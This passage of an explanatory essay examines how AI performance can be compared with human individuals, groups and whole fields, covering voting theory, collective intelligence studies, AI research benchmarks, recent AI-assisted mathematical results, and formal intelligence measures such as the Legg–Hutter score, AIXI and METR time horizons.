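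Voting doesn't require anyone to spot the expert. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which happens with probability

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98, summing over k from 51 to 101.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. A system that is right 90% of the time is far more accurate than any one of these people. It is also more accurate than a majority vote of 11 of them, which is right about 75% of the time, but less accurate than a majority vote of all 101.

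The 98% depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one question in five is misleading, and each person has a 20% chance of getting a misleading question right and a 70% chance of getting any other question right. Everyone still averages 60%, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. The majority gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more voters would not help. People who learned from the same textbooks probably find the same questions misleading, and copies of one AI model probably have even more of their errors in common.

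A group can also divide the work. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a thesis that simulates groups of AI agents, treats specialisation as a separate source of group ability, on top of extra members and joint decisions. Halmes also asks whether a group can do worse than its best member. With divided work it can, because coordination takes time. Suppose a job takes one person 1,000 hours and splits perfectly, but everybody has to spend an hour talking to each of the others. With n people, the job takes

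T(n) = 1,000/n + (n − 1) hours.

Ten people finish in 109 hours, and 32 people finish in about 62, which is the fastest possible time. A hundred people take 109 hours again, and a thousand take 1,000 hours, as long as one person working alone. Real organisations reduce the time spent communicating by having people talk mainly to their own team and manager, but some information is lost between teams.

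### Are some groups generally better than others?

People who do well at one mental test tend to do well at others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that the same is true of groups. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups and a wider mix of tasks.

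Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the next largest accounted for only 18%. Groups that scored high on this factor also did better against the draughts program. Across both studies, the factor's correlation with the members' average intelligence was only about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the variation, and its correlation with that of the most intelligent member was 0.19. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

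*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, relies on this result to argue that a group's ability depends more on how its members interact than on how able they are. Studies published since that result make this less certain. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups and they found no benefit from turn-taking. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and thought the evidence for a general factor in group ability was weak. In 2021, a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and again found a general factor. It seems fairly likely that groups differ in some general ability, but how much of this comes from the members' own intelligence is still in dispute.

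A more basic limit for comparisons with AI is that Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups. A group could have the highest score and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. The groups were also tiny and worked for hours, while the definitions of superintelligence concern thousands of people and years of work.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a single game, hosted by Microsoft, against anyone who wanted to join over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and each side had 24 hours per move. Several strong young players acted as coaches and published recommendations. Everyone could then vote, and their side played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

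Unlike the 101 independent voters, participants analysed positions together on a public message board, many of them with chess programs. One coach, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of this work, and from the tenth move to about the fiftieth the World nearly always played the move she recommended. So the game tested a small group of strong analysts, helped by many volunteers and by computers, whose choice the voters usually approved.

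The organisation broke down towards the end. Krush's advice on move 58 reached the voters late, and they chose a move that lost quickly. Many of them then protested by voting to give away the queen, and Microsoft threw those votes out. Kasparov also had the advantage of being able to read the World's message board, and he later admitted that he had read it.

The game shows that a crowd with good organisers can give the world champion serious trouble, which hardly any of its members could have done alone. It doesn't show that the best individual beats the best group, because this group had obvious flaws and one game is very little evidence. In 2025 more than 140,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a similar game. Kasparov was the crowd's opponent in 1999, but he is also part of humanity, so the best result humanity could achieve at chess includes what it could achieve by letting him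 play.

### An AI researcher against 24 experts

Some of the most careful recent comparisons between AI and several experts come from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same for everybody, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and must finish within 120 hours.

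Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much chip time each side needs to reach the same score. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the experts needed all 40 hours to reach their final score, Opus 5.5 reached it in about 17. It is fairly certain that Opus 5.5 was faster, but unclear by how much.

The human baseline is the best expert attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts but spread them over the eight tasks, with at least two on each and an average of three. The best of three people drawn from a bell curve is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the population average, compared with 1.9 for the best of 24. The model therefore beat something like the best of three specialists, all of whom worked alone. They were strong specialists, though, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI,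 Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, averaging $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for a human, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, one could run the model 32 times and keep the best result, which is the "best member" method again. This works on TasteVal because a scoring program can identify the best attempt. The comparison might therefore understate what the model could do with an equal budget.

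The tasks also favour the model because they have a quick and reliable score, which most real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison is harsh on the model because the experts had the scores, and with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. Still, I expect the lead to be smaller on messier problems.

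The model and the experts seem to have different strengths. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run to check. But the experts were no more original than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to label 540 of the models' official submissions and all of the experts', and none contained a component new to the literature.

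### Problems that a whole field left open

Problems that have been open for decades can be used to compare AI with everyone who has tried to solve them. The best examples are two results from autumn 2026, and people played a different role in each.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, takes about n³ steps by classical methods. Later methods had reduced these times by only slight factors, and many researchers came to assume that no algorithm could lower the exponents. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

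Claude found the algorithm. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee investigating open problems in the theory of cryptography had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but the model developed the new algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million tokens, perhaps 12 million words, without human input. Anthropic then gave the algorithm to the two researchers, who simplified it, strengthened it and derived further consequences.

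The algorithm's ingredients had been public for over 40 years. It modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Once people knew an improvement was possible, they made progress quickly. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain, and had extended the result to a family of related problems that the first paper had left open.

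This is a large achievement because specialists tried for decades to lower the exponent at all, but the improvement in running time is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6% smaller than n², and overhead would slow the real algorithm by far more than that. A definition that requires a system to do "far" better than people would have to specify whether "far" refers to the size of the improvement or the difficulty of achieving it.

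The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

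A person was involved throughout the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work, in which Levent Alpöge steered the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had Claude start in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where it might be possible to combine two ideas. Late in the work, according to the same report, Claude made a crucial suggestion. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He does not yet understand all of the proof.

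Anthropic reported that a member of staff had earlier asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it built on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's proof used many ideas people had already toyed with. He calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

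The 3SUM result is close to a comparison between AI alone and a field, at least for the discovery itself. The Riemann proof is a comparison between a mathematician using AI and a field that mostly worked without it. Claude evidently did a very large share of the work, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without Alpöge's guidance.

Outperforming a field is also easier than passing the expert-group test, in which the group spends 300,000 person-years on one problem. Matching that effort on the Riemann hypothesis would have taken about 1,800 people working full time every year since 1859. The actual number is unknown but must be far smaller.

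Open problems are also a biased sample, because they include only problems that people have failed to solve. Suppose mathematicians and an AI system both try 1,000 new problems. The mathematicians solve 900, and the system solves 500, including 50 of the 100 that the mathematicians did not solve. On those 100 open problems, the system leads 50 to 0, even though the mathematicians did much better overall. The Hindustan Times article reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September. That is strong evidence that AI can do things the field could not, or at least had not, but it doesn't show how often the reverse is true. Measuring that would require a set of new problems that both sides attempt from the start.

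### Do AI agents do better together?

If a million copies of a model can count as one superintelligence, it matters whether a group of AI agents does better than its best member working alone. Li and colleagues tested this on MoltBook, a social media platform whose users are more than two million AI agents. They used their own disguised agents to post questions and watched how the others responded.

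The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult problems from many academic fields. Li and colleagues compared the discussions with two models, each answering alone. Many of the platform's agents run on these models.

| Share of questions answered correctly | All 2,158 questions | The 35 with comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
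| At least one comment correct | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| Discussion as a whole correct | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The results for all questions mostly reflect a lack of responses, because 98.4% of the posts received no comment. The right-hand column is more informative but is based on very few cases. Four discussions contained a correct comment, and three reached the right answer as a whole, so the group did no better than its individual commenters. The models got five and seven right on their own.

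Results on easier tasks point to the same cause. In one task, Li and colleagues scattered the facts needed for a simple sum over several comments. Ninety-three of the 103 posts got no response from other agents, but 11 of the 12 replies that tried to solve the problem were correct. In another task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

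Agents on MoltBook have no shared task and no reason to answer, so the study is weak evidence about how a team would perform if one agent assigned work, others checked it and all had to respond. It is good evidence that large numbers alone do not make a collective, which Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also implies. Organised swarms of agents already do useful research. Chan and colleagues mention that two other researchers used them to cut the explanation of the main step in the 3SUM result from about 18 pages to 7. But that doesn't show that the swarm did better than its best agent would have done with the same amount of computing.

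### No control group

None of these comparisons comes near the expert-group test. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour. At that rate, the 600 million hours in the test would cost about $71 billion for one problem, and the definition covers nearly all kinds of task. The experts would also have to work with the tools of 2010, but experts recruited today know which methods have succeeded since then, such as using machine learning to predict protein shapes.

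Extrapolating from small groups to large ones requires knowing how the large group works, and a study of three people can't establish which model applies to 30,000. If the best member does the job, the expected score rises from 0.85 standard deviations above the individual average for a group of three to about 4.1 for a group of 30,000. If the group votes and one question in five misleads everybody, accuracy levels off at 80%. If everybody has to talk to everybody else, a group of 30,000 would take 30 times as long as one person on the 1,000-hour job.

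Historical records of what fields achieved avoid the cost, and they cover real cooperation over decades. But new records are becoming less useful as a human baseline, because researchers now use AI in their work. For instance, Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with writing and to check mathematical details.

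## Whether intelligence can be measured as a number

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang was giving a warning and very probably had no formula in mind. But similar multiples appear in forecasts and in proposals to limit AI, so it matters whether anything could make such a sentence true or false.

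Wang's claim would be easy to check if it were only about speed, because speed has a natural unit. But saying that one thing is a thousand times smarter than another requires a scale with a true zero, and it is not obvious that intelligence has one.

### Rankings, differences and ratios

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946. One type is the ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, because each scratches the one before. In laboratory tests, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum, so equal steps on the Mohs scale don't represent equal differences in hardness. Renumbering the three minerals 8, 20 and 500 would lose no information, because their order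 would stay the same.

On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

A claim makes sense on a scale if it stays true however one rescales the numbers within the rules for that scale.

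| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | A claim that makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length | A is 1,000 times B |

Wang's sentence makes sense only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale. A definition of superintelligence that adds a margin to a human score, s(d) ≥ h(d) + m(d), requires at least an interval scale for the same margin to mean the same thing everywhere.

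### IQ and chess ratings

An IQ score describes only a person's rank among people of the same age. The tester finds what share of them score lower, finds the point z on a standard bell curve with that share below it, and reports 100 + 15z. Someone who scores higher than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who scores higher than 97.7% gets 130. An IQ of 1,000 would mean z = 60, a rank of one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No population could be that large, so an IQ in the thousands doesn't describe anyone's rank.

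Early IQ tests divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old scored 150. This ratio doesn't work for adults, because a typical 60-year-old is not twice as able as a typical 30-year-old.

IQ tests have a further problem when used on machines. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) that the tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a person or even an ape, but a machine made of such programs could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at everything else.

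Elo ratings, which chess federations use, are more informative because differences between them predict results. If player A is D points ahead of player B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 400-point lead in Elo rating gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, whether the players are rated 1,400 and 1,000 or 2,800 and 2,400. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400.

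One can still get a multiple from Elo by using the odds, E/(1 − E), which equal 10^(D/400). By this measure, "1000x better at chess" means a lead of 1,200 points and an expected score of 0.999. The strongest chess engines are rated roughly 800 points above the best human, which makes them about 100 times better, though the comparison is loose because engines mostly play each other. The multiple also depends on what counts as a contest. A player with a 400-point lead is a 10 to 1 favourite in a single game, and would be a favourite by more than 5,000 to 1 in an 11-game match with no draws.

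Elo also assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so that anyone who beats stronger players must also beat weaker ones. Pelrine's wins over a Go program that was normally much stronger than any human show that this assumption can fail.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have discussed two other candidates. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* mentions measuring "optimization power in bits", which depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If one in 1,000 is, the system has about 10 bits of optimisation power, and if one in a million is, about 20 bits. A result a thousand times rarer therefore adds only 10 bits, though it may be worth far more or hardly any more. Hanson suggested a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs. It could show that a system produces 1,000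 times as much from the same inputs, but only for a task whose output comes in units, such as transcribing pages, and not for one like developing general relativity.

### A score over every computable task

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure any agent's intelligence with a single number that doesn't depend on how other agents perform. They started with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and made each part of it precise.

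The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a dollar if it is right. The best guess is one head, unless the coins are biased, which a clever agent would notice after a while. The agent's score, now usually called the Legg–Hutter score, is

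Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summing over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, described as a rule that chooses the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
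- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, written for a fixed "reference machine", a computer that can run any program.

Which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward leaves the weighting to each environment, which has to spread a total of at most 1 over time.

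The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter justify it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

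A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The first pays an agent for always choosing "up", the second for alternating between "up" and "down", and the third for winning at chess. Suppose the shortest programs for them are 0, 10 and 110, which are one, two and three bits long. (A real program for chess would be far longer.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of a simple learner | Reward of a chess program |
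| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "up" | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.65 | 0.125 |

The simple learner scores much higher, although it cannot play chess at all. Legg and Hutter likewise expect Deep Blue's score to be very low. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

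An agent that got the full reward in all three environments would score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. Adding more environments can't push the total above 1, because the reward in each is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because they can be read as probabilities. If coin flips supply the reference machine's input bits, the chance that the first flips match a particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10 and 110, so the first flips can't match two programs. The chances of matching each program therefore add up to at most 1.

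The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, because one computable environment gives every agent the maximum reward and another gives every agent none.

Under this cap, a system could reach Wang's multiple of 1,000 only if a person scored below 0.001, and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. Leike and Hutter add that the weights can be chosen symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2, in which case no agent could score twice as much as the random one.

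### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter described the agent with the maximum score in 2000 and named it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, each with the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of the environments that made the observation unlikely. It then works out how much reward each course of action would bring on average across the remaining environments, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process.

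AIXI is the best on average, but not in every situation. Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note, so by the 13th note an intelligent player always says "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the 13th. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and survive. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage returns as the set of tasks gets broader.

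No computer can run AIXI. To find K for an environment, one must know that no shorter program describes it, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Even if K were known, searching all possible futures would be infeasible. In principle, though, a computer can get close to AIXI's top score. Leike and Hutter prove that some computable agent comes as near to it as one likes, by using a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to a fixed round. With ten possible observations per round, a table for 20 rounds already needs around 10²⁰ entries, and there is no general way to find out what they should be.

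For the same reason, nobody can compute an agent's exact Legg–Hutter score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call it a purely theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. One way to approximate it is to generate random programs, treat them as environments and see how the agent does. In 2007, the closest thing to a usable test that Legg and Hutter knew of was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which grades letter puzzles by a computable form of complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 (the next letter is m), and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 (the next letter is g). People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter found the results intuitively reasonable, but it tests only prediction, not acting or planning.

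### Which worlds count, and on whose machine

Even a computable version would be open to the objection that the sum includes worlds nobody cares about. Most computable environments are nothing like a hospital or a law firm, so a system could excel in both and still perform poorly on average. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that they use the score as a guide to thinking and not literally. They suggest that one could limit the sum to tasks of present and future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. The score would then depend on people's judgement about which tasks are of interest, as Bostrom's "domains of interest" do.

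The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Different machines need programs of different lengths for the same environment, as a recipe takes more words in one language than in another. The difference is at most the length of a program that translates between the machines. Mathematicians often treat such a constant as harmless, but here it is an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

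Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In their example environment, an agent that first presses the left button gets the maximum reward for ever, and one that first presses the right button gets nothing for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the left button scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. The measure then rates the first kind of agent as more than 999 times as intelligent as the second because of one button press. A different reference machine could reverse the ranking.

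AIXI itself can perform badly, because it plans with the weights that its own reference machine supplies. For any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a very large weight to a world that acts normally while the agent keeps to that behaviour, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on the machine for doing nothing stays still as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, because it gives so much weight to the possibility that acting would end all reward. This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, while an agent that simply does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on the constructed one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective", although Hutter invented AIXI and co-wrote the original measure.

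These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say, and Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. One could, for example, require the machine with the fewest internal states. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proved in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) that some restriction is necessary. His later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a result that for any environment, there is a machine on which an agent's score depends almost entirely on that environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent.

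Nobody has found a neutral machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Requiring that the chosen machine translate easily to and from a standard one doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard one. So the Legg–Hutter score is probably a reasonable guide to which of two very different agents is more generally capable, but the ratio between two scores mostly reflects the choice of machine.

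### Comparing agents without a score

One way to avoid problems with numerical measures is to ask only which of two agents is more intelligent. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the logician Samuel Allen Alexander treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the winner of the election is the more intelligent agent.

Simple majority voting fails even with three environments. Suppose the first ranks three agents in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so none of them is the most intelligent. Alexander avoids such circles with a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which consistently specifies which sets of voters are large enough to decide. With a finite number of voters, the only ultrafilters are dictatorships, in which one environment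 decides every election. With infinitely many environments there are others, but mathematicians can only prove that they exist, not write one down. So the method shows that all such agents can be ranked consistently, but it can't be used to find out which agent is ahead in a close contest.

### Scales with no maximum

Hibbard had a different objection to Legg and Hutter's weights, which was that easy environments count for more than hard ones. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, also from 2011, he proposed arranging environments in sets of increasing difficulty and measuring an agent by the most difficult set it can pass, a scale with no upper limit because there is always a harder set.

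One version uses a guessing game between a predictor and an evader. In each round the evader picks 0 or 1 and the predictor tries to guess which. The predictor beats the evader if, from some round on, it always guesses right. An evader with enough computing time can work out what the predictor will guess and pick the other number. A predictor therefore generally needs more computing time than the evader to beat it, and a predictor's level is set by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. Every predictor that a computer can run, including a superintelligent one, loses to some evader, so in Hibbard's terms it has "finite intelligence".

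These levels are ordinal. Inserting an extra level between each adjacent pair would turn level 6 into level 12 without changing any agent. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) separates the idea of judging a predictor by the growth rates of the evaders it defeats from Hibbard's particular way of measuring growth. Any other way of measuring growth gives another intelligence measure. Some of these measures cannot rank every pair of predictors, because growth rates do not always have a single order. One running time can be far longer than another at some input sizes and far shorter at others, so on such a measure two predictors may differ without either being more intelligent.

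Alexander's other proposal uses infinite numbers directly. Ordinals are numbers for positions in an order. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, the first position after all the finite ones, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. For many ordinals, a computer program can describe the order up to that position, and such a program is called a code for the ordinal. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) considers machines that know mathematical facts, and defines a machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose codes it recognises as valid. A machine that recognises codes only for the finite numbers has level ω, and one that also recognises a code for ω has level ω + 1.

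Both machines have infinite levels, and either could be a fairly short program. We also can't tell from the second machine's level whether it can diagnose an illness. Alexander proves that a machine must have a higher level than another if it knows enough about the other, including that the other knows only truths. He takes this as evidence against machines that design ever more intelligent successors. That conclusion seems too strong for real AI, because engineers train models without being able to prove much about them, so a successor could easily exceed its designer.

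In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander asks whether real numbers are "rich enough to measure intelligence". For any two positive real numbers, some whole multiple of the smaller exceeds the larger. On a non-Archimedean scale, some values are so far apart that no whole multiple of the smaller reaches the larger. Alexander shows that on one version of the Legg–Hutter measure, certain agents all score 0, even though some of them in a sense outperform others. If intelligence in general were non-Archimedean, "1000x smarter" would be the wrong kind of claim, since it might be impossible to express the gap between two agents as a multiple. But the result applies to one version of one measure, and the paradoxical scores disappear when Alexander changes the version.

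### Measures that forecasters use

Forecasts of AI progress need numbers that somebody can measure today. The best known is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate p against the time t that people need. In a simple form the curve is

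p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

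Hours are a ratio scale, so 27 hours is 27 times one hour, but a model with a 27-hour horizon isn't necessarily 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Suppose a model fails a task if it makes a fatal mistake, and the chance of one is the same in every hour of work. A one-hour horizon then means a 50% chance of a fatal mistake per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5%. One could describe the same progress as a 27-fold longer horizon, a 20-fold lower failure rate, or a rise in hourly reliability from 50% to 97.5%, which is slightly less than a doubling.

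The time horizon can also become infinite while ability stays finite. Imagine a model that succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks and at 60% of all longer ones, whether they take people a month or a century. Its success rate never falls to half, so its time horizon has no limit, although it fails two long tasks in five. The same is true of any system that matches people at every task length. Steady doubling, however, always leaves the horizon finite. Ten more doublings would take it from 27 hours to about 27,600, or some 14 working years. So if AI does come to match people at every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, but that would be due more to how the horizon is defined than to ability growing towards infinity.

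*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes its yardstick from differences between people. In the forecast that accompanies it, a superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median researcher at a leading AI company. If b is the best person's score and m the median professional's, the system needs

s ≥ b + 2(b − m).

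This improves on "vastly better" because it ties the margin to a gap that people have some feeling for, and it requires only an interval scale, which chess already has. With the best player at about 2,850 and a typical grandmaster at about 2,500, the threshold is 2,850 + 700 = 3,550, close to the ratings of the strongest engines. But if the median comes from club players at 1,600, the threshold rises to 5,350, far above any engine's rating.

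Most fields have no equivalent of Elo, so the threshold depends on the scale chosen. Suppose the median researcher takes 100 hours to find a bug, the best takes 10, and the system must lead the best by twice as much as the best leads the median. On a ratio scale, the best is ten times faster than the median, so the system must be 100 times faster than the best and find a bug in 6 minutes. On a scale of bugs per hour, the median manages 0.01 and the best 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.28 bugs per hour, or about 3.6 hours per bug. On a scale of hours saved, the best saves 90 hours over the median, so the system would have to take 10 − 2 × 90 = −170 hours, which is impossible.

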